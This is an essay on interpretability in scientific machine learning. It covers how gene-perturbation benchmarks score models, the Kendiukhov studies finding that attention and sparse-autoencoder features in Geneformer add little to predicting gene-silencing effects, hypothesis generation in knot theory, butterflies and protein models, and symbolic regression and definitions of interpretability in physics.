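Raskutti and colleagues, following Vollenweider and Bühlmann, recommend comparing a model with the best constant prediction. But their formula also averages over untreated cells, as in the middle row, so this model would still pass. The comparison works only if the score excludes untreated cells.

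A model's score also depends on which response genes are counted. Most genes hardly react when any one gene is silenced, so a model could score well by predicting no change everywhere. Some researchers therefore score only genes whose activity changed detectably. This tests whether a model can predict how those genes respond, but not whether it can identify which genes respond, so wrongly predicting changes in hundreds of other genes doesn't lower its score. The list of scored genes also depends on the size of the experiment, because measuring more cells makes smaller changes detectable. The same model could therefore get a different score from a larger experiment on the same biology.

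### Direct effects and drug targets

If silencing gene $g$ changes the activity of gene $j$, it may act on $j$ directly or through other genes. Comparing treated with untreated cells gives the total effect, which includes every route. Raskutti and colleagues define the direct effect by comparing cells in which all the other genes, $M$, have the same activity $m$:

$$\sup_m D\big(P(Y_j \mid \mathrm{do}(g), M = m),\; P(Y_j \mid \varnothing, M = m)\big)$$

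Here $\varnothing$ stands for no silencing, $D$ measures how far apart two distributions are, and $\sup_m$ takes the largest difference over all values of $m$. They suggest that direct effects are better for choosing drug targets, because intervening on a gene that only influences $j$ from upstream may not be effective.

For most drugs, a target's total effect on the disease seems a better starting point for choosing it than its direct effect. Statins, for example, block an enzyme that liver cells need to make cholesterol. The cells respond by putting more receptors on their surface, and these remove cholesterol from the blood, so much of the benefit is indirect. Direct effects become important when a researcher wants to know how the drug works, or whether it will also work in a tissue where one of the intermediate genes is inactive.

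Conditioning on all the other genes can create a false link between two genes, although Raskutti and colleagues also write that it removes backdoor confounding. Suppose $g$ has no effect on $j$, but a third gene, $m$, is active whenever $g$ works or $j$ is active. Experimenters silence $g$ in a random 200 of 400 cells.

| | Untreated cells | Cells with $g$ silenced |
|---|---|---|
| $j$ active, among all cells | 100 of 200 (50%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
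| $j$ active, among cells with $m$ active | 100 of 200 (50%) | 100 of 100 (100%) |

The top row correctly shows no effect. In the bottom row, every silenced cell has $j$ active, because nothing else could have activated $m$. The formula would therefore give a direct effect of $g$ on $j$ where there is none. Randomizing $g$ does not prevent this, because the selection happens after the treatment.

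The same thing can happen when $m$ does lie between $g$ and $j$, if something unmeasured affects both $m$ and $j$, a likely candidate being the cell's stage in its division cycle. Taken literally, the definition can also hide a real direct effect, because the "other genes" include $g$ itself, and silencing $g$ affects other genes only by changing $g$'s activity. A safer definition would leave $g$ out of $M$ and have the experimenter set the other genes instead of selecting cells by them, replacing $M = m$ with $\mathrm{do}(M = m)$. In the example, forcing $m$ to be active in every cell would leave $j$ active in half the cells in each group. Doing this for thousands of genes at once is impossible, so biologists have to choose a few intermediate genes and silence or activate them together with $g$.

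### Attention and gene regulation

Experiments on every gene in every kind of cell would be expensive, so biologists would like to get some of the answers from existing models. Geneformer and scGPT are transformers trained on about 30 million and 33 million single cells, respectively, and they treat genes roughly as a language model treats words. Cells control their genes partly through transcription factors, proteins that raise or lower the activity of particular target genes. Both models' developers suggested that attention could help reveal which transcription factors regulate which genes.

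Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, tested this with 37 analyses. The main data came from a public experiment that silenced genes one at a time in K562 cells, a line of leukaemia cells. For each of 280 silenced genes, Kendiukhov took Geneformer's attention between that gene and every other gene in 2,000 untreated cells, then checked whether the genes with high attention were the ones that changed when the first gene was silenced. Attention scored 0.704 and the simple correlation between the two genes' activity scored 0.703, where 0.5 is guessing. Kendiukhov had chosen layer 13 beforehand using brain tissue, so a lucky choice of layer does not explain the result.

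Both did worse than baselines that ignored which gene the experimenters had silenced. Across 151 silenced genes, ranking the other genes by how much their activity varied between untreated cells scored 0.88. Ranking them by average activity or by the share of cells with no detectable activity also did better than attention, scoring at least 0.81. Evidently, many of the genes that respond to one silencing also respond to others, like the stress gene in the invented example.

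A weak score could still improve predictions when combined with a strong one, so Kendiukhov trained a classifier on 559,720 pairs of genes, 2.8% of which showed a response, and tested it on silenced genes left out of training. Using only three properties of the responding gene, the classifier scored 0.895. Adding attention lowered the score by 0.0004, and adding correlation lowered it by 0.002. Results were similar with other classifiers and harder splits of the data.

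In another control, Kendiukhov matched each gene that responded with five similar genes that didn't. Attention then scored 0.609 but again added nothing to the classifier. These two findings are hard to reconcile, because perfect matching would have made the three properties useless, and attention should then have helped. Either the matching left some differences, or pooling all the silenced genes in one classifier hid a small signal.

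The pattern held in a second cell type, although attention did better there. In retinal cells with 1,167 silenced genes, attention scored 0.747 and correlation 0.658, but the three properties together scored 0.942, and adding attention raised that by only 0.0001. In an experiment that activated 77 genes in K562 cells instead of silencing them, attention scored 0.55 and correlation 0.65.

Kendiukhov also switched off attention heads, the parallel units that compute attention within a layer. Removing the 50 heads that best matched known regulation, out of 324, lowered the score from 0.704 to 0.701, which was not significant. Removing 20 random heads lowered it significantly, to 0.697. Kendiukhov concludes that the "regulatory" heads matter less than random ones, but removing 50 random heads made no significant difference either. Removing every head in layer 14 left the score at exactly 0.704,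 as did disabling part of layer 15. These null results may have been inevitable, because changes to later layers could not have affected the score if it came from attention at layer 13.

The study's title is also stronger than its evidence. Attention correlated with co-expression, the tendency of two genes to be active together, at about 0.31 to 0.42 in both models. But Kendiukhov compared Geneformer's attention with TRRUST, a database of known links between transcription factors and their targets. Attention in layer 15 scored 0.750 at identifying these links, compared with 0.649 for correlation in expression. After controlling for co-expression, 97% of attention's association with the links remained. In a supplementary note, Kendiukhov accordingly restates the conclusion to say that attention contains some regulatory information, but that for predicting the effects of silencing a gene, it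 adds nothing beyond the properties of single genes.

### Sparse autoencoders and gene regulation

Attention is only one part of a transformer's computation. A companion study, *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026), examined the activity that passes from layer to layer. Each of Geneformer's 18 layers represents a gene by 1,152 numbers, which a sparse autoencoder rewrote as 4,608 features with at most 32 active at a time. Each layer's autoencoder learned from 1 million gene positions, sampled from about 4 million in 2,000 untreated K562 cells. The autoencoders for scGPT's 12 layers had 2,048 features each and learned from 3,000 immune, kidney and lung cells.

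This produced 82,525 working features for Geneformer and 24,527 for scGPT. To label them, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes that activated each feature most and checked whether they shared a function in any of five databases. They did for about 52% of Geneformer's features and 31% of scGPT's. One feature, for example, responded most to genes that cells use to divide. Features also tended to be active together in groups, 141 in Geneformer and 76 in scGPT.

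To find out whether Geneformer uses these features, Kendiukhov picked 50 with rich labels from layer 11 and set each to zero. In the median case, the outputs for genes that matched the label changed 2.36 times as much as the outputs for other genes. The same test on scGPT gave a ratio of 0.98, but Kendiukhov no longer had the cells' real activity levels and had to enter 1.0 for every gene, so this result is weak evidence about scGPT. The Geneformer result is good evidence about what the model computes, but it only shows an effect on the model's predictions, not on cells.

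The gene-silencing test was meant to connect the features with cells. Kendiukhov used 100 silenced genes, with 20 cells for each; 48 of the genes were transcription factors listed in TRRUST. Silencing changed at least one feature in 92 of the 100 cases. Kendiukhov then tested whether the genes behind the changed features included unusually many of the silenced factor's known targets. They did for only 3 of the 48 factors, or 6%, far below the study's preset success criterion of 30%. So the features usually changed when a gene was silenced, but the changes rarely pointed to the factor's own targets. Kendiukhov ran this test only on Geneformer, so the title's claim about regulatory logic goes beyond the evidence for scGPT.

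The autoencoder might have missed the relevant features because it had been trained on only one kind of cell, so Kendiukhov trained new ones on an even mixture of K562 data and data from the three tissues. At layer 11, 5 of the 48 factors now passed, and fewer did at the other three layers tested. Kendiukhov concludes that the limit lies in Geneformer itself. But none of those five had passed before, and all three that had passed before now failed. If the test were detecting real links, some factors should have passed both times. The lack of overlap makes the successes look like chance and raises doubts about whether the test could have found regulatory information that was there.

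### The model, the benchmark or the readout

The poor results may be due to the benchmark as well as the models. There is good reason to suspect the models, because they learned from cells that nobody had altered, and many regulatory networks could produce the same patterns of activity. But TRRUST lists only a fraction of real links, and many of those may not operate in K562 cells. It is also meant to list a factor's direct targets, while silencing a factor has indirect effects as well, so a feature that correctly followed an indirect effect would have counted as a failure. When Kendiukhov compared several methods with such databases on brain tissue, two algorithms built for finding regulatory networks scored 0.523 and 0.526, and attention scored 0.524. These scores are all little better than guessing, which suggests that the benchmark may be at fault.

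The readout could also have missed what the models contain. Attention and single features are convenient summaries, and the information might be spread over the whole of a layer. Three experiments could help tell these explanations apart:

| Suspect | What to change | Result that would support the suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| The model's training | Train the same model further on gene-silencing data, and keep the readout and the test | The score rises for silenced genes that were not in the new training data |
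| The benchmark | Replace TRRUST with links measured in the same kind of cell | The unchanged model scores much better |
| The readout | Predict responses from all of a layer's activity at once | The predictions beat those based on single-gene properties |

Both studies lack a positive control, a case in which the right answer is known and the method finds it. Kendiukhov acknowledges this for the attention study and notes that no method for finding causal links between pairs of genes is yet standard at this scale. That study did include simulated networks, but it made the simulated attention by adding noise to the true network. This assumes that training encodes the network in the attention, which is what a positive control would have to show.

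A better control would simulate cells from a known network and train two transformers, one on untreated cells only and the other on both untreated cells and cells with silenced genes. Suppose the second transformer correctly predicted the effects of silencing genes that were never silenced in its training data. If attention and sparse autoencoders still failed to recover the network from it, the problem would be in those methods. If they recovered the network from the second transformer but not from the first, the difference would be due to the gene-silencing experiments in the training data.

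## Explanations used to suggest hypotheses

A laboratory that can silence only a few genes has to decide which ones. Geneformer's features were poor evidence about gene regulation, but they could still be worth consulting if they made a good choice more likely. In 1938, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach distinguished the context of discovery, in which scientists look for a hypothesis, from the context of justification, in which they give reasons to believe it. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure when he dreamed of a snake seizing its own tail. Chemists accept the ring because of how benzene behaves, not because of the dream.

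An explanation can therefore be useful in discovery even if it is false. The pancreas study, for example, found that fat cells lie closer to the islets in people with diabetes. This finding is based on measured distances, so it would hold even if the heatmaps had described the networks inaccurately.

This only works if her test is independent of the heatmap. If she had counted vessels on the same slides that produced it, a chance feature of those slides could have both suggested the hypothesis and appeared to confirm it. The heatmaps must also point to something real more often than an easier way of guessing would. An unfaithful explanation can suggest a correct hypothesis by chance, but there is little reason to expect it to do so repeatedly.

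### When opacity does no harm

The philosopher Eamon Duede argues that a network's opacity is a problem only when scientists treat its output as a claim that needs justifying. If they merely use the output to direct their attention, they can justify the final claim by their field's usual methods, without mentioning the network.

Duede gives an example from seismology. In 2018, Phoebe DeVries and colleagues trained a network to predict where aftershocks would follow a large earthquake. The network scored 0.85 and the best existing theory scored 0.583, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. They then compared the network's predictions with known physical quantities and found three, including the maximum change in shear stress, that accounted for nearly all the variation in the predictions. Geophysicists had not thought these quantities relevant. Duede points out that a theory built on these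 quantities would need sound physics and successful predictions of its own, whether or not the network represents the quantities internally.

That seems right, but the case is weaker evidence for the value of deep networks than it first appears. In 2019, Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo matched the score of 0.85 with a logistic regression that had two fitted parameters, so a much simpler model could have shown that the theory had room for improvement.

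Mizrahi, in *AI4Science and the Context Distinction*, turns the same idea into a guideline that scientists should use black-box systems in discovery but not in justification. Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, think the outputs of interpretability methods can contribute to scientific understanding, but only as part of research that tests them.

The two contexts are harder to separate when the test is imperfect. Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 leads with an experiment that detects 80% of the true ones and wrongly passes 5% of the false ones.

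| Share of leads that are true | True leads that pass | False leads that pass | Share of passes that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | about 50 | 14% |
| 10% | 80 | 45 | 64% |

The experiment is the same in both rows, but a lead that passes is much more likely to be true if it came from a better source. The source therefore affects how far anyone should believe the result, at least until someone repeats the experiment. It also affects the cost of each true lead that passes, which at £10,000 a test is £1.25 million in the first row and £125,000 in the second. Duede's argument is strongest in mathematics, where a correct proof guarantees that a statement is true.

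### Explainable AI as a tool of exploration

Duede defends using opaque models for discovery. Zednik and Boelsen (2020) argue in *The Exploratory Role of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that interpretability methods make their own contribution to discovery, and they describe three ways this happens.

First, the methods can show which regularity a model has learned. Shapley values might reveal whether Deep Patient predicts diabetes mainly from patients' weight or from their age, and might also point to a factor nobody had considered. Zednik and Boelsen conclude that Sullivan's link uncertainty is a kind of opacity, namely ignorance of the reasons for a prediction. They admit this is mostly a point about words. They also accept that Shapley values and heatmaps cannot show whether a regularity is causal, which leaves much of Sullivan's problem unsolved.

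Second, software can search for small changes to an input that would change the prediction. In an invented example, such a search finds that Deep Patient's predicted risk of diabetes falls most when a patient both loses weight and has no sleep apnoea. Doctors could then test whether excess weight leads to diabetes mainly in people who also have sleep apnoea. Zednik and Boelsen call this an insecure kind of causal inference. "Causal inference" is too strong a term, since the same search, applied to a model that predicts storms from barometer readings, would suggest changing the reading to prevent a storm. Their journal version, *Scientific Exploration and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), refers more cautiously to starting points for investigating relationships that may be causal.

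The third use is in cognitive science, where a description of how a network performs a task can serve as a hypothesis about how the brain does it. Radoslaw Cichy and colleagues showed 118 photographs of objects to people in brain scanners and to a network trained to recognize objects. For every pair of photographs, they measured how much the responses differed in each layer of the network and in each brain region. They compared the two sets of differences and found that the order of the network's layers matched the order of the stages of human vision. The comparison also suggested that the parietal cortex, an area towards the back of the head, helps to categorize objects, a hypothesis that neuroscientists can test without the network.

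### The knot theorem

The best-known success of this kind is in knot theory. A mathematical knot is a closed loop in space, and mathematicians study knots through invariants, quantities that are the same for any two knots that can be deformed into each other. One invariant, the signature, is a whole number that comes from algebra. Others describe the geometry of the space around the knot. Davies, Veličković and colleagues suspected an undiscovered connection between the two types. In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (2021), they trained a network to predict the signature from a long list of geometric invariants. It was right for 78% of the knots not used in training, against a baseline of 25%.

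To find out which inputs mattered, they measured how sensitive the network's loss $L$ was to each input $x_i$, averaged over all the knots in a dataset $\mathcal{X}$:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{X}} \left| \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \right|$$

The three inputs that stood out were a length $\lambda$ for travelling along the knot and the real and imaginary parts of a complex number $\mu$ for travelling once around it. Together they describe the shape of a doughnut-like surface around the knot. A second network trained on only these three inputs predicted the signature about as well as the first, which confirmed the choice of inputs without relying on the gradients.

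The mathematicians then plotted the three quantities against the signature and combined them into a new one, the natural slope:

$$\mathrm{slope}(K) = \mathrm{Re}(\lambda/\mu) = \frac{\lambda\,\mathrm{Re}(\mu)}{|\mu|^2}$$

The slope is close to twice the signature, $\sigma$. For one knot with 12 crossings, $\lambda$ is 27.72 and $\mu$ is $-1.28 + 0.51i$, which gives a slope of −18.6, while twice the signature is −16. A linear model using only the slope was right 78% of the time, as often as the original network.

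Their first conjecture was that the gap between the slope and twice the signature is never more than a constant times the knot's volume, plus another constant. Several large datasets supported it, but it was false. The team found counterexamples by building knots from braids of a special form. Davies, Juhász and colleagues (2021), in *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots*, proved a corrected version:

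$$|2\sigma(K) - \mathrm{slope}(K)| \le c\,\mathrm{vol}(K)\,\mathrm{inj}(K)^{-3}$$

Here $c$ is a constant, $\mathrm{vol}$ is the volume, and $\mathrm{inj}$ is the injectivity radius, which is small when the space around the knot contains very short loops. This radius had been among the most important inputs after the first three.

So attribution provided a shortlist of inputs, and people supplied the formula for the slope, the conjectures, the counterexamples and the proof. Duede argues that even the shortlist saved only computing time, because the team could have trained networks on different subsets of the inputs. That is true, but the saving can be large. Twenty inputs have 1,140 possible subsets of three, and training a network on each for an hour would take almost seven weeks.

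The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2021) thinks that conventional statistics would probably have been enough to find the connection. He also considers it misleading to say that deep learning guides intuition, because he thinks it mostly marks many conjectures as false and a few as worth studying. That is still a fair account of what a tool for discovery should do. The linear model's success supports his claim about conventional statistics less than it may seem to, because nobody could have fitted the model before someone had thought of the slope, which is not a linear function of the three inputs. Other flexible methods might well have produced the same shortlist, though.

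Attribution contributed more to the team's second case, which concerned polynomials that mathematicians believed they could calculate from certain very large graphs. The parts of each graph that most affected the network's predictions contained unusually many edges of one type, although the network had no information about edge types. This finding led the team to a way to split every graph into two simpler parts and a formula that calculates the polynomial from them. The team could not have tried every subset of the inputs, because some of the graphs have hundreds of thousands of nodes. Davis agrees that deep learning played a much larger part in this result, but compares its use to what experimental mathematicians have done for decades.

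AI systems have since taken over more of the work. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* sorts recent advances into counterexamples to statements people had been trying to prove, and new applications of known techniques. An AI found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about when a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse. The counterexample was hard to find but quick to check. Another advance concerned how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Most mathematicians had expected a known, elegant arrangement to be essentially the best possible.

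In 2021, people had to interpret the network to get a conjecture from it. When a system outputs a counterexample or a proof, people can check it without interpreting the system. Scientists who study cells or butterflies have no such quick way to check a suggestion, so its quality still matters a great deal to them.

### Known and unknown concepts

Sparse autoencoders have been popular but disappointing. In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue that the disappointing results come from tasks in which the researcher names a concept in advance, and the good results from tasks in which the goal is to discover the concept.

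Two large studies supply most of the negative evidence. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues compared classifiers on 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used sparse-autoencoder features did no better than those that used the language model's own activity, even when data were scarce or some labels were wrong. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts and found that four simpler methods detected them better than a sparse autoencoder did. Asking a model to write about a chosen concept also worked better than turning up the matching feature. After such results, a team at Google DeepMind lowered the priority of research on sparse autoencoders.

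Peng and colleagues find this unsurprising. A sparse autoencoder only approximates a model's activity, so its features cannot contain more information about a concept than the activity itself. But a classifier for a chosen concept, such as basketball players, doesn't help someone who doesn't know which concept to look for.

Their main positive example is a study that Movva led on why some news headlines attract more readers. The researchers used a language model to turn each headline into a list of numbers, trained a sparse autoencoder on the lists, and selected the autoencoder's features that best predicted engagement. A language model then named each selected feature by comparing headlines that activated it strongly with headlines that did not. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model directly, counting phrases or sorting the headlines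 by topic, and human raters found the hypotheses more helpful.

An unreliable feature does less harm when researchers use it to suggest hypotheses than when they use it for detection. Suppose a feature named "surprise" misses half of all surprising headlines. It is a bad detector, but it may still be good enough to suggest that surprising headlines get more readers. Researchers can then test that hypothesis by labeling every headline for surprise themselves.

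The division between known and unknown concepts is less clear than their argument requires. Peng and colleagues mention newer studies in which sparse autoencoders do well with known concepts, and they don't claim that such uses will fail. Their team includes people who worked on the main study they cite, so independent comparisons would strengthen the evidence. They call a concept "unknown" if the researcher could not have named it as the answer beforehand. Even a familiar concept such as surprise can meet this definition, so a hypothesis can be unknown in this sense without being new to science.

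### Butterflies, fish and an undocumented white patch

In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) tested whether the approach works for images in ecology. They used DINOv3, a general-purpose image model that divides each picture into patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers. Nobody can score a method on discoveries that haven't been made yet, so they checked whether it would rediscover existing knowledge that it had not been given.

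They began with everyday scenes in which people had outlined objects of 151 kinds. The sparse autoencoder had 16,384 features and learned from other images, without labels. For 26% of the kinds, at least one feature located the object reasonably well. The figure was 8% for each of two standard ways of breaking data into components, 3% for clustering, and 58% for an improved type of sparse autoencoder.

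The method was then trained on about 56,000 photographs of fish. By the same standard, it found features for 7 of 10 body parts in a separate set of images, and it did better on parts that covered more of the images. This is a concern for researchers hoping to make discoveries, because an overlooked trait may well be small or rare.

The last test was closest to real research. Some subspecies of the butterflies *Heliconius erato* and *Heliconius melpomene* have evolved to look almost identical, but biologists have found small differences that distinguish them. The team trained sparse autoencoders on about 25,000 butterfly photographs and ranked the features by how well each one separated two look-alike subspecies:

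$$\text{selectivity} = 2\left|\,P(\text{higher in } \textit{erato}) - 0.5\,\right|$$

Selectivity is based on the probability that the feature is more active in a random photograph of one subspecies than in a random photograph of the other. If that probability is 0.9, the selectivity is 0.8.

A butterfly expert on the team examined the top five features for each of three look-alike pairs. Twelve of the 15 matched a known difference, such as the fringe of the hindwing or the position of a red patch. Two activated too diffusely to interpret with confidence. The last responded to a white patch on the upper forewing, where biologists have no well-documented difference for that pair. The ranking also revealed a photograph labeled as the wrong species.

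The white patch is the kind of suggestion the method is meant to produce. It might be a real difference that biologists have overlooked, or it might reflect how collectors chose, stored or photographed the specimens. Someone could find out by measuring the patch directly in butterflies from other collections. Beattie and colleagues have not done this, and they present their work as a test of a tool and do not claim any new biology. The results are encouraging, but the expert knew what the study was for, and the team did not compare the method with a simpler one on the butterflies.

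### Labels for a protein model

A butterfly expert can see what a feature responds to on a wing, but features of a protein model are harder to judge because they respond to positions in long chains of amino acids. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, studied a model that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. They sampled 141 features that were active fairly rarely, all from one layer, and asked three separate questions about each: whether the places where it is active have something in common, whether someone can describe what that is, and whether the description makes correct predictions.

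For the first question, they gave a language model five stretches of protein and asked it to pick out the intruder, the one where the feature was not active. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time, and a feature passed if the language model was right at least half the time. Seventeen features passed.

The language model judged mostly by which amino acid the feature marked. A simple rule that looked only at the marked amino acids was right in 36.3% of all trials, compared with 34.3% for the language model, and 16 of the 17 features also passed under that rule. In 150 trials where the intruder had the same most common amino acid as the other stretches, the language model was right only 15.3% of the time, no better than guessing. Passing therefore showed that a feature was consistent, but gave little evidence that it tracked anything beyond one amino acid.

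For the other two questions, the language model wrote a one-sentence description of each feature in a separate step. Jedryszek and Crook split each description into a claim about the amino acid and a claim about its surroundings, and checked both, mostly against a curated protein database. All 17 claims about amino acids were correct, as were 11 of the 16 claims about surroundings that they could test.

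The choice of comparison was crucial. One feature was described as marking the amino acid proline at structural boundaries. But it was active on 86.5% of all prolines, and those were slightly less likely than other prolines to be at a boundary, so the feature detected proline in general and the description was misleading. Another feature marked the histidine in a three-part motif found in kinases, a large family of enzymes. Compared with all amino acids, the motif was 4,516 times as common where this feature was active, but a factor of about 40 comes simply from marking histidines. Compared only with other histidines, the motif was still 114 times as common, which is good evidence that the feature tracks it.

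This procedure can expose a wrong label and confirm a familiar one, but it has more trouble with a new pattern, because a database cannot confirm what nobody has entered in it. Several descriptions mentioned surroundings that the database did not cover, such as a position inside a cell membrane, and Jedryszek and Crook did not score those parts. A new pattern would first have to recur in proteins that nobody had used to write the description, and then hold up in a comparison with the same amino acid elsewhere. After that, researchers would probably need to test it in a laboratory. The motifs that the study confirmed were all well known already, and the study did not test whether Boltz-1 uses these features to predict structures.

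### What a suggestion needs

Searching through thousands of features makes it easy to find one that looks impressive by chance. Suppose biologists have 50 photographs of each of two subspecies and 16,384 features that have nothing to do with the difference between them. Each feature's selectivity score then has a standard error of about 0.12. If the features vary independently, the highest score will typically be about 0.46, which means that feature is higher in one subspecies in 73% of comparisons. If the biologists reported only the top five features, these chance differences would look like a finding. Researchers can guard against this by saying how many features they searched and testing the best ones on new photographs.

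Choices made earlier in a study can have the same effect. Jedryszek and Crook report that their first sample of features showed no benefit from the filter they were testing, so they focused on a range where other data suggested it would help. Because they disclosed this, readers know to treat the benefit as provisional.

A suggestion should also be new, and whether it is new depends on who receives it. "Surprising headlines get more readers" may be new to an editor but familiar to a psychologist. Biochemists already know the kinase motif and databases already list it, though finding it shows that the method can detect real patterns. Among the butterfly features, the white patch is the most likely to be new because it was undocumented, which is also why it did not count towards the study's success rate. If researchers tune a method to rediscover known traits, it may get better at finding obvious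 traits without getting better at finding overlooked ones.

Next, the suggestion must have a consequence that someone can check without the model. For example, a biologist could refute "The white patch is larger in one subspecies" by measuring the patches, whereas "Feature 4 separates the two subspecies" is only a claim about a sparse autoencoder. The consequence should also differ from what a more ordinary explanation would predict. Finding more prolines near structural boundaries would not have supported the proline label unless prolines there activated the feature more often than prolines elsewhere.

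Finally, the suggestions as a group should succeed more often than those from a simple baseline with the same budget. Jedryszek and Crook tested a filter that keeps features that reappear when the sparse autoencoder is retrained from a different random start. With a budget of 17 evaluations, the filter found 9 features that pass the intruder test, while choosing at random would find about 2. Ranking the features by how consistently they marked a single amino acid found 12 and needed only one sparse autoencoder. The comparison somewhat favours this simpler ranking, because Jedryszek and Crook thought of it after seeing the results on the same features, and because the intruder test favours features that mark one amino acid. Even so, the simpler ranking's shortlist of 25 features included four of the five that marked functional sites such as zinc-binding positions, while the filter kept only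 one.

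## Laws, fast simulators and measurements in physics

Machine learning has uses in science beyond suggesting hypotheses. In physics, one team may want to find a new law, another to make a simulation run thousands of times faster, and a third to turn noisy telescope data into an image. All three might use a neural network, but they need to know different things about it.

### Structure and content

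Gambhir and colleagues describe these needs with two words that physicists often use interchangeably. "Interpretability" concerns a model's structure, and whether someone can follow, or at least approximate, how it gets from inputs to outputs. "Explainability" concerns its scientific content, and whether someone can connect its parts or behaviour with what physicists already know. Wetzel and colleagues instead use "interpretable" to cover both, while Cynthia Rudin calls a model interpretable if people can read it as built, and uses "explainable" only for attempts to make sense of a model afterwards.

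A model can do well on one count and badly on the other. Cosmologists use a short formula, fitted to simulations, to describe how the density of dark matter falls with distance from the centre of a clump. They can see exactly how the formula works, but they can't say why it has that shape. A simulation that computes the strong nuclear force from first principles implements established theory, but it is too complicated for anyone to follow in detail. Gambhir and colleagues use such cases to place scientific goals on a map, roughly as follows.

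| Goal | Need to understand the structure | Need to connect it with known physics |
|---|---|---|
| Discovering something new | High | High |
| Modelling from first principles | Lower, since the computation may be too complex to follow | High |
| Building a surrogate, a fast copy of an existing simulation | Low | High |
| Making a workflow that others can reproduce | High | Lower, since others must be able to repeat it even if the science is wrong |

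They also claim that every scientific use needs at least one of the two properties. This is hard to test, because they accept even partial understanding. They give AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, as an example of a model with neither property, but add that biologists can explain part of its success, because parts of a protein that lie close together tend to have correlated histories of mutation. By that standard, almost any model that works would count as partly explained.

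### Searching for a formula

Physicists who want a law often turn to symbolic regression. A popular program for it is PySR, which Cranmer (2023) introduced in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl*. PySR stores every formula as a tree. For example, $k \sin\theta$ has four nodes: the multiplication sign, $k$, the sine and $\theta$. The search, which *SymTorch* (2026) sets out in detail, goes roughly like this:

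1. The program creates several separate populations of formulas.
2. It draws a few formulas from a population and usually picks the one with the best combination of accuracy and simplicity.
3. It copies the winner and alters the copy by changing, adding or removing a node, or by swapping a branch with another formula.
4. It simplifies the result, adjusts the constants to fit the data, and decides whether to keep it.
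5. It repeats this many times and records the best formula found at each length.

To compare formulas of different lengths, the program needs an exchange rate between error and length. *DeepPySR* (2026) gives the usual cost as

$$\text{cost}(f) = L(f) + \beta\, c(f),$$

where $L(f)$ is the prediction error, $c(f)$ is the number of nodes, and $\beta$ is the penalty for each node. The output is a list called a Pareto front, on which the only way to reduce the error is to accept a longer formula.

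A pendulum shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a student measures the force that pulls a 1 kg pendulum bob back along its arc, at angles of 1°, 2° and so on up to 10°. Her typical error is 0.05 newtons, and the true force is $9.8 \sin\theta$ newtons. With $\theta$ in radians, the list would look something like this:

| Formula | Nodes | Mean squared error, 1° to 10° | Force at 90° | Force at 180° |
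|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.94$ | 1 | 0.24 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| $9.77\,\theta$ | 3 | 0.0025 | 15.3 | 30.7 |
| $9.8 \sin\theta$ | 4 | 0.0025 | 9.8 | 0 |

Over the measured range, the last two formulas differ by at most 0.003 newtons, so her data can't separate them, and any penalty for length favours the wrong one. *The Dynamics of Discoverability* (2026) describes PySR's rule for choosing a single formula. The rule considers only formulas whose error is within 1.5 times the lowest, and picks the one with the largest drop in the logarithm of the error per added node. The straight line scores about 2.3 and the sine about 0, so the program would return the straight line. At 180°, where the bob is balanced directly above the pivot, this formula predicts a force of more than three times the bob's weight, but the real force is zero.

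Measurements at wider angles would expose the mistake, since at 60° the straight line is 1.7 newtons too high. But the search can only return formulas made from the operations the user allows. If the student had left out the sine, no amount of data would have produced the right formula.

Newer systems use language models trained to write formulas from data. *SymbolicLM* (2026) reports one that found the correct form, ignoring the values of constants, for 57.98% of the problems in a benchmark of known physics formulas. Calculating that score requires already having the correct formulas, so a physicist looking for a new law needs some other reason to prefer one formula to another.

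### Short formulas and basic principles

Rowan and Doostan (2025), in *On the Definition and Importance of Interpretability in Scientific Machine Learning*, argue that researchers have relied too heavily on the length of an equation to judge whether it is interpretable. They examined how 16 works on discovering equations used the word "interpretable". In all 16, it meant sparsity, or a compact formula made of familiar functions. In half, it also meant that a reader can easily tell how the formula behaves over a wide range of inputs. It referred to terms with a known physical meaning in only two.

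Their main thought experiment is about a beam that is fixed at one end. Someone pushes the free end with force $F$, measures how far it moves, $u$, and fits the formula

$$u = \lambda_1 F - \lambda_2 F^2.$$

An engineer would recognize ordinary elastic bending in the first term and a stiffening effect in the second. She would also distrust the formula for forces above $\lambda_1 / 2\lambda_2$, where it implies that pushing harder bends the beam less. If $F$ is instead the hours a student spends preparing for a test and $u$ is the student's score relative to the average, the formula is just as short, but it is no longer clear what the terms mean or whether to believe the downturn. So the engineer understood the formula because of what she knew about beams, not because it was short.

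A long formula can also have a clear meaning. Rowan and Doostan quote one for the energy stored in a stretched elastic material, with too many logarithms and exponentials to read at a glance. Engineers still know what it represents and where it belongs in the theory of materials. Rowan and Doostan think this would be true even if the formula were an ordinary neural network. Knowing this is enough for an engineer to calculate how a part will deform, but not to understand why the material stiffens.

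Rowan and Doostan propose that a learned model is interpretable if someone can derive it from basic physical principles, or if it is an empirical component of a model derived from them. The energy formula and the measured value of the gravitational constant both qualify as such components. Which principles count as basic depends on the field: an engineer may take the laws of thermodynamics as given, while a statistical physicist derives them. The proposal resembles Hempel's deduction from laws, and they connect its value with Kitcher's idea of unification. In the terms of Gambhir and colleagues, it is a definition of explainability.

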